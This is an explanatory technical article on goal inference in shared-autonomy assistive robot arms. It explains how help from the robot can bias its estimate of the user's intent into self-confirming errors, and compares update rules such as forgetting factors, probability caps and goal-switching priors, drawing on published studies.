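# Inferring a user's intent when the robot's help has already shaped their input

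## How assistive robots infer a goal from commands

In shared autonomy, a user and an assistance program control one robot together. The program infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. Surgeons, wheelchair users and operators of remote machines all use versions of it, but the clearest example is the assistive robot arm, which a person with a motor impairment steers to pick up a glass or a piece of food. The arm's hand can move in six ways (three directions and three rotations), but a typical joystick controls only two at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch between control modes. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews with users of these arms, who generally do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

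A program could take over much of this work if it had the user's goal. Asking the user to state the goal every time is clumsy, and sometimes impossible because the goals form a continuum, such as where exactly to set a cup down or how large a bite to cut. So most systems infer the goal from the commands the user is already giving.

Take a person who steers an arm by joystick towards one of two cups, A on the left and B on the right. The robot does not know which cup the person wants. Control then runs in a loop of four steps, many times a second:

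1. The user pushes the joystick. This is the command.
2. The program revises its goal estimate, the probabilities it currently assigns to A and to B.
3. The program contributes motion of its own, the assistance, and the arm moves.
4. The user sees what the arm did and gives the next command, which may differ from the one they would have given without help.

The difficulty arises when the program returns from step 4 to step 2. It treats the new command as fresh evidence about whether the user wants the cup, even though its own help partly caused that command.

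### From a command to a goal estimate

The state, x, is where the arm and the cups are. The command, u, is the user's joystick input at one moment. The goal, g, is the outcome the user wants, here "grasp A" or "grasp B". The value function Q_g(x, u) scores how well a user who wants g will do if they give command u in state x and steer sensibly from then on. If less time is better, a command that shortens the way to B has a high Q_B.

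From these the program builds a user model, an assumption about how likely each command is, given the situation and the goal. The common choice is a noisily rational user (also called Boltzmann-rational), who picks better commands more often without always picking the best one:

p(u | x, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(x, u))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program computes the exponential for every available command and divides each by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how reliable the model assumes the user is. At β = 0, every command is equally likely and carries no information about the goal. As β grows, the model assigns less probability to mistaken commands.

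Javdani and colleagues write the same model in terms of costs, with the sign reversed. They take it from maximum entropy inverse optimal control, a method that can also learn the cost function from demonstrations. For their robot arm experiments, they wrote the cost function by hand. The cost is constant while the robot's hand is far from an object, then falls linearly as the hand gets close. They chose this shape because they had observed that users move fast at first and slow down to line up the grasp.

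Each command then updates the goal estimate b(g) by Bayes' rule:

b_new(g) ∝ p(u | x, g) · b_old(g)

Suppose the joystick allows only left and right, and that at every step a user who wants cup B pushes right with probability 0.7, while a user who wants cup A pushes right with probability 0.3. The program starts by giving each cup a probability of 0.5. One push to the right raises the probability of B to 0.7, a second raises it to about 0.84, and a third to about 0.93 (0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93).

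That figure depends heavily on β. Doubling β changes 0.7 and 0.3 to roughly 0.84 and 0.16, and the same three pushes then put the probability of B above 0.99. The multiplication also assumes that each push is separate evidence and depends only on the goal and the position. If something else influenced all three pushes, 0.93 may be far too high.

### From the estimate to help

One of the most widespread ways to turn an estimate into motion is blending, where the robot executes a weighted average of the user's command and the assistance a:

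executed motion = (1 − α) · u + α · a

The blending weight α ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the program does. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes both fixed weights and weights that change during use, typically rising with the program's confidence in the goal. Blending is usually combined with what Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-act, in which the program first settles on one goal and then helps only towards that goal.

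They see two drawbacks. Averaging two sound commands can produce a dangerous one. If a user steers left of a vase and a program steers right of it, the average may steer into the vase. Also, a program that helps only once it is confident of the user's goal may give no help for most of the task.

Their alternative is to help before the goal is clear, by choosing the assistance with the best expected value over all the goals:

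a* = the a that maximises Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here Q_g also accounts for the assistance. When the hand is midway between two cups, A and B, some way ahead, moving forward brings it closer to both. The arm therefore moves forward even when each cup has a probability of 0.5, while the pulls to the left and right cancel. If the probability of B is 0.93 and the cost grows steadily with distance, the sideways pull toward B is about 85 per cent of what it would be if B were certain.

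This rule is an approximation. The exact problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state (here the goal) is hidden, and solving it for continuous motion is intractable. The approximation, called hindsight optimization, plans as if the goal will become known at the next time step. A robot that plans this way never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because they expect the user to keep giving commands, which provide information without the robot having to seek it.

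### A user who plans as if alone

To compute Q_g for the user, the program needs to settle what the user expects the arm to do. Write T(x' | x, u, a) for the real dynamics: the probability that the situation changes from x to x' when the user gives command u and the program adds assistance a. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user plans with

T^u(x' | x, u) = T(x' | x, u, 0)

that is, as if the robot's own action were always zero. An earlier paper by Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, has the user executing a policy for a known goal "without knowledge of assistance". The result is an assistance-independent user model: commands depend on the situation and the goal, and the help has no place in the formula.

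The assumption is that, for a given goal and arm position, a person would choose among commands with the same probabilities whether the arm is pulling towards B, pulling towards A or doing nothing. This is weaker than it may sound, because the user's commands can still depend on where they see the arm, and the likelihood is calculated from that position, however the arm got there.

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption puts "the burden of goal inference entirely on the system". They describe an alternative model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which users adapt to the robot to varying degrees, as more general but computationally intractable for continuous states and actions.

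The problem is also circular, because the right help depends on how the user will respond, the response depends on what help the user expects, and that help depends on how the program reads the response. Assuming that the user expects no help removes one of these dependencies. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues removed another by having the program plan its help as if the user were about to let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish the task. With these simplifications and a simple cost function, the value functions have a closed form, and the program can infer the goal and assist 50 times a second.

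In a user study, ten people with robotics experience grasped a canteen, a block and a cup, once with expected-value assistance and once with a blending method that Dragan and Srinivasa published in 2013. Expected-value assistance was faster and needed less joystick input, but participants felt more in control under blending. They also tended to prefer blending, though not by a statistically significant margin. One participant disliked the feeling that the arm "has a mind of its own".

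In a harder test, Javdani and colleagues had 23 able-bodied people line up a fork over one of three bites of food, and compared direct control, blending, expected-value assistance and full autonomy. Blending was no faster than direct control. Its predictor was below its confidence threshold for 69 per cent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach it. By then the user had usually done the tedious part, turning the fork to face down. With expected-value assistance, the entire alignment took 18.5 seconds on average. It also had a higher success rate than blending, and this time users ranked it higher.

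In a third experiment, 28 participants each tied ribbons around boxes while a separate robot stamped them. The expected-value method avoided all collisions, while a predict-then-act planner spent 0.44 per cent of trial time in collision. However, the expected-value method took longer overall (65.9 seconds against 60.6).

The gains in these experiments are good evidence for helping under uncertainty, but they don't show that people ignore the help, because none of the experiments compared the assistance-independent user model with another. In the grasping study, some users relied on the assistance and others resisted it. Javdani and colleagues end by asking for richer user models.

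### What current systems assume

Goal inference in 2026 uses new components, such as language models that propose goals and neural networks that set the level of help, but its central likelihood function has hardly changed.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to suggest goals like "open the oven" as the scene changes, and weigh these suggestions by the user's joystick input. Their likelihood, P(a_H | s, θ), is the probability of the user's command a_H given the state s and the candidate goal θ. It is higher when the command's direction more closely matches the robot action that the candidate goal would require. This action is hypothetical and computed separately for each candidate, and the formula does not include the help the arm is actually giving. Fu and colleagues call their update "functionally identical" to earlier Bayesian work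 on shared autonomy.

Two of their design choices limit the damage that a misreading could cause. They cap the probability of any goal at 0.95, and they give assistance a weight of only 0.1, applied once a goal's probability has passed 0.8. With help this weak, treating the user as unassisted is probably a fair approximation, but it becomes less accurate as the weight increases.

The zero-assistance assumption seems odder in systems designed to make the user react to the robot. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that users cannot tell which goal the robot has inferred. Its robot arm exaggerates its path towards the inferred object so that the user can let go if the robot is right or correct it early if it is wrong. The paper still makes the zero-assistance assumption, though in different notation. It uses the standard noisily rational likelihood,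 which scores a command by the progress the arm would make if it moved by that command alone, minus a penalty for effort.

Letting go of the joystick scores exactly zero for every goal, so the model can get little or no evidence from it. But in this system a satisfied user is supposed to let go, so doing so should count as strong evidence that the model's estimate is right.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar through touch and motion. The robot arm responds sluggishly to commands that point away from the inferred goal and, once confidence in that goal is high, pulls towards it. The twelve participants rated this method higher than ordinary shared autonomy on measures including how much they had adjusted their operation to the robot's cues. The likelihood used to infer the goal compares each command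 with what the policy for each goal would do, and has no term for the pull.

One possible way around the problem is to train the inference and the help together. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called BRACE, which adjusts its goal inference according to how well the assisted task turns out. The likelihood still has the form exp(−β · cost), where the cost measures how far the command departs from the best one in angle and strength. Training could in principle tune the likelihood's parameters to users who react to help, but the training commands come from simulated users, so BRACE can learn only the reactions built into the simulation.

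CASPER, by Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), infers the user's intent in each subtask before helping with it, so the movements it interprets within that subtask are all the user's own. The user controls the robot alone while a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text) works in the background. When several runs of the model agree on an intention, the robot asks the user to confirm it, and carries out the task by itself only after they do.

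In a study with 13 participants, CASPER reached a success rate of 88.9 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for unassisted control. The drawback is that the user gets no help while the goal is uncertain, which is when expected-value assistance had its advantage in the feeding study. Participants in the experiment by Fu and colleagues also complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

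### How help gets into the evidence

Help can contaminate a goal estimate through the robot's position and through the user's behaviour. A cure for one leaves the other in place.

Contamination through position can arise when a program infers what the user wants from the arm's motion. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) uses the position of the robot's hand to update the probability that each object is the goal, raising it for objects consistent with the approach and lowering it for the others. This is sound in the paper's tests, which replay recordings of a single operator working without assistance, so all the motion was the operator's. The paper leaves assistance for later work. If the program also moved the hand, the same rule would treat the program's motion as the user's.

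Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, estimate the user's goal from a motion signal M and the user's gaze, and give the program more control as the estimate becomes more certain. Their abstract describes M as the motion of the robot arm, but their method section describes it as the directional control input. If M is arm motion, the program's assistance enters the likelihood directly, and increasingly so as the program takes over, whereas joystick input would exclude the program's motion.

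Javdani and colleagues warned in 2015 of positive feedback, in which a robot's own motion makes it more confident in the goal it has inferred. To avoid this, they multiply only the probabilities of the user's inputs, calculating each from the robot's position when the user gave that input.

That remedy doesn't account for how assistance changes the user's behaviour. In the two-cup example, the probability of B is 0.93 after three pushes to the right. The user does want B, but the assistance now swings the arm further right than they expected, so they push left to counter it. Although the program has recorded the position correctly and counts only the joystick input, it still treats the push as evidence for cup A, and the probability of B falls back to 0.84. Someone moving the same arm from the same position without help would have had no swing to counter. The command depended on the goal,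 the position and the help, but a likelihood of the form p(u | x, g) includes only the position and the goal.

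## How a wrong guess can confirm itself

In the two-cup example, the arm's help provoked a push that lowered the program's confidence in a correct guess. A wrong guess can also produce evidence that strengthens it. The result is a self-confirming estimate, meaning a goal estimate that gains confidence from motion or behaviour it caused. This does little harm when the guess is right, since the user just gets help sooner. But when the guess is wrong, the program grows more confident as it moves the arm toward the wrong object, and the user has to work against it.

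### Reading the goal from the path

The easiest way to get a self-confirming estimate is to infer the goal from the path the arm has taken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, give a formula for inferring a goal from a path. The idea is that if someone's path so far would be a poor way of getting to a goal, they probably want something else. Write s for the starting position, x for the present position and C for the cost of a stretch of path:

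b(g) ∝ p(g) · exp( C(s→g) − [C(s→x) + C(x→g)] )

p(g) is the prior probability of the goal, and C(s→g) is the cost of the best path from the start to the goal. The term in square brackets is the cost of the path so far plus the cost of the best path from the current position to the goal. If the path so far lies on the best route, this term equals C(s→g) and the exponential is 1. The exponential gets smaller as the cost of a detour increases.

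Dragan and Srinivasa use this shortcut because the exact calculation, which other researchers had developed to predict where pedestrians are heading, is intractable for a robot arm. The term C(s→x) is the same for every goal, so it drops out when the program makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the arm's start and current position matter, regardless of how it got from one to the other or who moved it.

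Suppose one goal is at −10 on a line and another is at +10, the hand starts at 0, and cost equals distance. The program gives the goal on the right a slightly higher prior, 0.55. The user does nothing, and the program moves the hand 2 units to the right.

- For the right-hand goal, the exponent is 10 − (2 + 8) = 0, which gives a factor of 1.
- For the left-hand goal, it is 10 − (2 + 12) = −4, which gives a factor of e⁻⁴.

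The odds for the right-hand goal therefore rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. They started at 0.55 / 0.45 ≈ 1.22 and are now about 67, which is a probability of 0.985, even though the user has not touched the joystick. The program chose the motion because it slightly favored that goal, then treated the motion as new evidence for it, so it counted its initial preference twice. Another 2 units to the right would raise the probability to 0.9997.

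The user could undo this by bringing the hand back, since the estimate depends only on where the hand is now, but blending may prevent that. Suppose the program has a weight of 0.8 and commands full speed to the right while the user pushes the joystick fully left. The arm moves at 0.2 · (−1) + 0.8 · (+1) = 0.6 of full speed to the right, and under path-based inference that motion counts as further evidence that the user wants to go right.

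Dragan and Srinivasa state their formula for the path of the user's inputs, and applied that way it counts no evidence twice. A program can double count if it applies the formula to the arm's path instead, since its own help has shaped that path. This is easy to do with a joystick, which supplies speeds rather than positions, so the only path available is the one the user and program made together.

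Dragan and Srinivasa warn about a slower version of the loop. Users steer differently (some go straight for the goal, others move along one dimension at a time), so a robot might learn each user's cost function from the paths they complete. If the robot helps aggressively towards a wrong goal, those paths will include the user's attempts to resist it, and the robot will learn from corrupted data. A wrong guess in one task could then distort the guesses in later ones. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), their longer account of blending, lists "the closed loop between prediction and user behavior" among the open challenges.

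### Counting only the user's commands

Javdani and colleagues avoid the double counting by treating only the user's commands as evidence:

b(g) ∝ p(g) · p(u₁ | x₁, g) · p(u₂ | x₂, g) · …

Here x₁ is the arm's position when the user gave the first command, u₁, and the formula has no factor for how the arm got from x₁ to x₂. In the example on the line, the program moves the hand 2 to the right, the user gives no command, and the estimated probability of the right-hand goal stays at 0.55. If the user then pushes left, with the same weight as in the two-cup example (0.7 against 0.3), that probability falls to 0.34. The path-based estimate at the same position would still be about 0.985.

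Current systems still use this update, and Chen and colleagues add a weight that trades the stability of the estimate against its responsiveness.

A figure in the 2015 paper by Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell illustrates the remedy. The arm moves forward without any input from the user, and the goal probabilities don't change. But whether they always stay the same depends on how the program treats moments when the user does nothing.

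### Waiting beside the wrong target

A joystick at rest amounts to a command of zero, and the user model assigns that command a likelihood like any other. Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni, in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, give the 2015 likelihood as

p(u | x, g) ∝ exp( Q_g(x, u) − V_g(x) )

where V_g(x) is the value of being in situation x for a user who wants g and steers well from there. The model's user expects no help, so they expect the hand to stay where it is if they do nothing. Doing nothing then costs them one moment at the current cost, c_g(x), and leaves them where they were. In symbols, Q_g(x, 0) = −c_g(x) + V_g(x), and therefore

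p(0 | x, g) ∝ exp( −c_g(x) )

In Javdani and colleagues' cost function, the cost for a goal, c_g, falls only near the object. Far from both cups, the cost is the same for A and B, so a pause doesn't favor either cup. Near cup A, the cost for A is lower, so every moment without a command multiplies the odds for A by exp(c_B − c_A).

The effect can be fast. Say the cost per update is 0.1 when the hand is far from a goal, and the hand is now close enough to A that the cost for A has dropped to 0.02. One update without input raises the odds for A by only 8 per cent, but at 50 updates a second, one second of waiting multiplies them by e⁴, the same factor as in the path example.

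So when the arm stays near a target, the system gives that target more probability, even if the help brought the arm there. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result. It is compatible with the 2015 figure if the hand in the picture is still outside the zone where the cost falls, or if the software skips the update when the joystick is at rest. The inference is reasonable for a user working alone, because someone who wanted B would be unlikely to leave the hand beside A. With assistance, the user may have let go of the joystick to see what the arm was doing, or may be pressing the button that switches control modes.

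Pushing gently away from A may not help either. Suppose a user beside A pushes towards B, on the far side, at a fraction f of top speed. The cost is c far from any object and a lower r·c beside A.

- If the user wants B, the exponent is −c(1 − f): zero for a full-speed push and −c for doing nothing.
- If the user wants A, it is −rc(1 + f), since they lose ground that they will have to make up.

The push counts in favour of B only if f is greater than (1 − r) / (1 + r). With the numbers above, r is 0.2 and the threshold is two thirds of top speed. Below that, the program's estimated probability of A rises while the user is steering away from it.

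In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) found a failure of this kind when they searched the method's public code for weaknesses. Their search algorithm varied the positions of two bottles and the steering errors of a simulated user, ran 10,000 scenarios per trial, and kept the ones in which the arm took longest to reach the right bottle. They expected trouble from noisy users and from bottles close together, but were surprised that even a nearly perfect user could fail if one bottle stood close behind the other. The arm stopped at the first bottle on its way to the second, although the user kept steering towards the second.

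They traced the failure to the falling cost near an object, which concentrated the probability on the nearer bottle. Removing that term tested the cause directly, though in only two examples, and the arm reached the right bottle in both. The simulated user's commands also contributed, because they weakened as the hand approached the next point on its planned path and the program's high-confidence pull cancelled them. Pushing at full strength freed the arm, but a real user would have to "fight" the robot to do so.

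Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, later searched for failures more efficiently by using a neural network to predict how a scenario would turn out. They found failures with a nearly optimal user even when the objects were far apart, where the earlier search had found none. These failures may have a different cause. Both searches look for the worst cases, so they don't measure how often a user would encounter one. Bhatt and colleagues call the failures rare. They had a person copy the simulated user's motions to recreate four of them.

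There is a simple fix for the waiting problem. HARMONIC, a collection of recordings of 24 people spearing marshmallows with a robot arm, uses a changed likelihood, as Aronson and colleagues report:

p(u | x, g) ∝ exp( Q_g(x, u) − Q_g(x, 0) )

This scores each command against doing nothing. Doing nothing scores zero for every goal, so it leaves the estimate unchanged wherever the arm is. The gentle push is now interpreted correctly too. Its exponent is +cf for B and −rcf for A, so any push away from A towards B favours B. The drawback, as in legible shared autonomy, is that the program learns nothing when a satisfied user lets go.

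Fontaine and Nikolaidis also suggest shrinking the zone of falling cost when objects stand close together, penalising actions that would make the program very sure of one goal, or allowing for some chance that the user changes their mind. Allowing for a change of mind keeps the program from becoming completely certain, as does the cap of 0.95 that Fu and colleagues put on any goal's probability. At the rate above, three seconds of waiting would turn even odds into e¹² to 1, and the user would then need 15 pushes like those in the two-cup example to put the other goal ahead, compared with four if the probability were capped at 0.95.

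### Looking at the thing to avoid

In the cases so far, the program misread the arm's own motion or a pause, though the user had done nothing misleading. But help can also lead the user to behave in ways that look like evidence for the wrong goal. The clearest demonstration is Aronson and Admoni's 2022 study of eye movements, *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*.

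Gaze is an attractive signal because people tend to look at an object before they reach for it. In the earlier work by Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni, a model that used the sequence of a person's glances identified the right marshmallow out of three in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 53 per cent for a model that used joystick input. Those figures come only from recordings of trials in which the robot gave no help, so the arm could not react to where the person looked.

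In the 2022 study, a wrong guess could confirm itself. Twelve participants used a joystick to make a robot arm grasp one of two cups, whose handles pointed in different directions, so each required a different rotation of the hand. Because of the pandemic, participants controlled the arm from home over a video link, with an eye tracker on the laptop. Each did four trials without assistance, then four in each of three assisted conditions, in which the program inferred the goal from the joystick alone, from gaze alone, or from both together (the merged condition).

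Trials with gaze alone took significantly longer than trials in either other condition. Aronson's (2022) thesis, *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control*, also reports questionnaire responses. Participants felt less in control with gaze alone than with the joystick alone, and rated the robot lower on doing what they wanted and on perceiving their goals accurately.

One reason was that in 33 of 95 trials (35 per cent), the participant never looked at either cup in a way the system could identify. They may have remembered where the cups were, or seen them out of the corner of an eye. In those trials, the program helped only with the part of the motion common to both cups and left the rest to the user.

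Wrong evidence was worse. The estimate from gaze typically stayed near 0.5 until the participant first looked at one of the cups, then jumped almost to 1, whereas the estimate from the joystick climbed gradually. A stray glance or an eye-tracker error could therefore send the arm straight to the wrong cup. Participants who tried to steer it away had to watch the robot's hand and that cup to avoid a collision, and the program took these looks as confirmation that they wanted the cup. Aronson and Admoni report that participants found it nearly impossible to break out of this loop. One description of the gaze-only condition was "like trying to hold onto a slimy eel while it attempts to wriggle away". Some participants gave up and changed their goal to match the robot's, which made the estimate correct after the fact.

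Every look in this loop was the participant's own, and the arm's motion did not enter the evidence directly. The error came from how the model interpreted the looks. As Aronson and colleagues had pointed out in the earlier paper, people look both at objects they want and at objects they are trying not to hit. A model that registers only which object someone is looking at can't distinguish the two. This confusion does limited damage when users move the arm without assistance, because they seldom steer toward the wrong cup. Here, the assistance moved the arm toward the wrong cup, which gave the participant a reason to look at it.

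The study does not establish how common the loop was. The longer average times combine trials in which the program had no evidence with trials in which it had locked on to the wrong cup, and participants' remarks aren't enough to separate the two. The study was also small, and its single fixed camera made depth hard to judge. It does show convincingly that a signal can outperform the joystick on recordings but do worse once the robot acts on that signal.

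### When pushing back works

A joystick is normally better than gaze for correcting a wrong guess, because pushing away from the wrong cup both moves the arm away and provides evidence against that cup. Gaze doesn't move the arm, and users need their eyes to steer. In the gaze-only condition, the program ignored the joystick when inferring the goal, so even a full-strength push towards the other cup would not correct the estimate, as Aronson and Admoni note.

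They also prove a result about why commands tend to be informative at the right time. If two goals require the same motion, the user's command does not distinguish them, but the program doesn't need to know which one it is. If the goals require different motions, a user who steers well will give different commands. The more that depends on moving correctly, the less likely a noisily rational user is to give the wrong command. Let n be the number of available commands, R_min the value lost by taking the second-best action instead of the best, and R_max the value lost by taking the worst. Once R_min is large enough that the program follows the best command whenever the user gives it, the program's expected loss is at most

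R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (n − 1))

With five commands, R_min = 2 and R_max = 4, the bound is 1.40. Tripling both stakes, to 6 and 12, lowers the bound to 0.12 because the exponential in the denominator grows faster than R_max.

The result assumes that the user follows the noisily rational model and can give whichever command is best. It does not cover users who push differently because of the help, or a joystick that controls only two directions at a time. In the cup study, people generally began by moving the hand forward and levelling it, which they had to do for either cup. For those 20 seconds or so, the joystick input gave no information about the goal. An early glance at the right cup helped a good deal, since the 21 merged trials with an early prediction from gaze were faster than trials with the joystick alone. But the joystick input would not have contradicted an early glance at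 the wrong cup during that time, and over all trials the merged condition was no better than the joystick alone.

Commands also stop correcting a wrong guess when the goals lie in line with each other, like the two bottles in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's paper. A user pushes forward whether they want the near bottle or the far one, so the commands don't change the odds until the hand reaches the near bottle. By then the falling cost has started to raise that bottle's odds, and only a strong push will overcome this effect.

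A user in that position may not know that there is something to correct. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an arm moves efficiently towards a tissue, and a cup lies in the same direction. In the gaze study, only one of the twelve participants correctly identified which conditions responded to their eyes, so the others had little chance of correcting the robot by deliberately looking elsewhere.

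*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) offers some evidence that giving users feedback helps a robot infer their goals. In its experiment, the robot's inferred goal matched the user's actual goal more of the time, and changed less often, when an interface gave the user feedback. The inference program was the same with and without feedback, so the improvement must have come from how people used the joystick.

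## The goal estimate as something the user has to steer

If people use the joystick better once they can see the robot's goal estimate, steering the arm partly means steering the estimate. Aronson and Short (2024) start from this idea in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*. They make no assumption about how users behave, because users who keep adapting to the help will eventually break any such assumption. They treat the arm and the assistance program as one machine that the user controls, and ask how hard that machine is to steer.

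Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, describes a machine by its input, output and internal state. Here the input is the user's command, the output is the arm's motion, and the internal state is the goal estimate, which changes with the commands but isn't visible to the user. The program still contains its assistance-independent user model, but this analysis treats the model only as a rule for updating the estimate from commands, so the results hold whether or not the model describes the user correctly.

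### Evidence that only adds up

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log b_new(g) = log b_old(g) + log p(u | x, g) − log Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every goal, so with two cups, subtracting the equation for A from the equation for B removes it. What remains is an equation for the log-odds, λ = log( b(B) / b(A) ):

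λ_new = λ_old + v, where v = log( p(u | x, B) / p(u | x, A) )

The log-odds λ is 0 when the cups are equally likely and rises as B becomes more likely. The formula adds the latest command's evidence, v, to λ_old without shrinking λ_old, so λ is a running total of all the evidence so far. Control engineers call this a pure integrator, and a constant positive input makes it grow without limit.

Suppose each command towards B adds 0.2 to the log-odds, as it does if a user who wants B gives that command with probability 0.55 and a user who wants A gives it with probability 0.45. After 40 such commands λ is 8, and the probability of B is 0.9997. If the user then decides to go for A, each command towards A subtracts 0.2, so it takes 40 of them to return to even odds, and more before the program favours A. At 50 updates a second, those 40 commands take only 0.8 seconds. But the time needed to change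 goals is proportional to the time already spent steering towards the old one, so someone who has steered towards B for ten seconds needs another ten to return to even odds.

Javdani and colleagues assume that the assistance does not lead users to change their goals, and for a user whose goal stays fixed, a running total is the right way to combine independent evidence. But the program uses the same running total for a user who wanted A all along and whose early commands it misread. The proportion is only a rule of thumb, because some commands carry more evidence than others. A user who can find a command that distinguishes the goals more sharply can correct the estimate sooner.

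Some evidence suggests that users have trouble leaving a goal they never wanted. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), 26 novices drove a simulated robot by keyboard with several methods, one of which combined Javdani and colleagues' algorithm with an obstacle-avoidance rule. When the robot passed through a wrong target on the way to the right one behind it, this method treated the wrong target as the goal and kept the robot from leaving, so the robot oscillated. Only one participant liked this method best. Still, no trial with it ran out of inputs before reaching the goal, so users did manage to leave the wrong target. The experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from the accumulated evidence and how much from the falling cost near a target, which trapped the arm in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's simulations.

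### Letting old evidence fade

Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old total by a forgetting factor k, between 0 and 1, at every update:

λ_new = k · λ_old + v

With steady commands, the log-odds now level off at v / (1 − k), where the loss at each step equals the gain. With k = 0.9 and v = 0.2, they settle at 2, a probability of about 0.88. Seven opposite commands then bring the estimate past even odds, compared with 40 before.

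Forgetting also helps with the waiting problem. In the earlier example of an arm idling beside cup A, each update without input added 0.08 to the log-odds for A, or 4 per second. With k = 0.9, the log-odds could never exceed 0.8, which is a probability of 0.69.

The drawback is that the program can't become very confident, however clear the user's commands are. A system that waits for a probability of 0.9 before helping would never help this user. The evidence also fades when the user pauses, as does any prior information about which goal was likely.

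A designer can't set how fast the estimate reverses and how fast it fades separately, because both depend on k, the fraction of the log-odds kept at each update. After a long run of equal commands, it takes log 2 / −log k opposite commands to return to even odds, and the same number of idle updates for half of the log-odds to fade. For k = 0.9 that number is about 6.6, or 0.13 seconds at 50 updates a second, so a user who paused to press the mode button would lose most of the estimate. A half-life of one second requires k ≈ 0.986. The log-odds then settle at about 14.5, which is near certainty, and a reversal after any long run takes a full second.

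Aronson and Short also suggest a term that responds to the change in the user's input, v_t − v_{t−1}. If this term were simply added to the original update, the log-odds would drop suddenly when the user reversed direction, but the accumulated total would still grow without limit. They leave tests of such changes to future user studies, so we don't know how the forgetting factor would feel to a user.

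### Stability against responsiveness

Forgetting is one of several ways to keep an estimate movable. An older one is to assume that the user may change their mind. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) gives the goal a probability of 1 − Δ of staying the same from one step to the next, and divides Δ equally among the other goals. Before each new command, some probability moves from the favoured goal to the others. This shift is largest when the program is most confident, whereas k reduces the log-odds by the same fraction every time.

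A cap, like the 0.95 that Fu and colleagues put on any goal's probability, does not affect the evidence until the estimate reaches the limit. The table applies each rule to the example above, assuming two goals, commands worth 0.2 each, and a pause that carries no evidence of its own.

| Update rule | Probability of B after 40 commands | Opposite commands needed to return to even | Probability of B if the user pauses for 10 updates instead |
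|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0.9997 | 40 | 0.9997 |
| Forgetting factor, k = 0.9 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Chance of switching, Δ = 0.01 | 0.96 | 12 | 0.87 |
| Cap at 0.95 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.95 |

The cap looks attractive here because it has no drawback during a pause. Fu and colleagues also average the user's input over one second, which steadies the estimate but delays its response. Whatever the estimate, the program stops helping if the averaged input points away from what every candidate goal requires. This rule covers cases where the user's goal is not among the candidates or the help is wrong. It works when the user pulls back from every candidate, but not when the user turns from one to another, because the new command fits one of the goals.

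*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) argues that the goal estimate should fade back to uniform when the user stops, because a program with no commands to go on and no prior reason to favour a goal should treat all goals as equally likely. In simulation, this approach did about as well as recursive Bayesian updating (87.46 per cent against 87.43). The simulated user steered noisily along a straight line to the goal, which is a much easier case than a person who stops halfway to look.

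The benefit of allowing for goal switches is clearest when goals do change. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, simulated 500 moving targets that picked a new destination from about 45 options every 30 to 100 steps. A filter that assumed a fixed goal gave the true goal an average probability of 0.17. Allowing for switches raised this to 0.31. But when the filter overestimated how directly the target moved (the equivalent of setting β too high), its goal estimate swung back and forth from one step to the next. Learning that parameter during the run steadied the estimate and raised the average to 0.34. The filters only observed a target, so the study did not test them with a user who reacts to help.

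Two of the 2026 systems adjust how much each observation counts but leave the running total in place. Genua and colleagues use a smoothing factor s, set to 0.2. Writing L(g) for the combined likelihood of the motion signal and the gaze, their update amounts to

b_new(g) ∝ b_old(g) · [ s + (1 − s) · L(g) ]

The bracket never falls below 0.2, so a single stray glance can't rule a goal out. But the effects of repeated observations multiply, and older observations keep their full weight. The estimate reached 90 per cent confidence in 2.6 seconds on average. The paper describes the system as responsive to changes of intent, but participants picked up items in a prescribed order, so the experiment did not test a change of mind during a reach.

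Chen and colleagues estimate the user's goal with a likelihood that combines a comparison over the last six commands, which is smooth but slow to follow a new goal, with the direction of the current command, which is quick but noisy. They tested goal changes with twelve participants, who grasped objects on a desk. In some trials a sound told them to switch objects partway, or to switch and then switch back. Ordinary shared autonomy brought the user's and the program's commands no closer together than no assistance did, and in the trials with repeated switching it drove them further apart.

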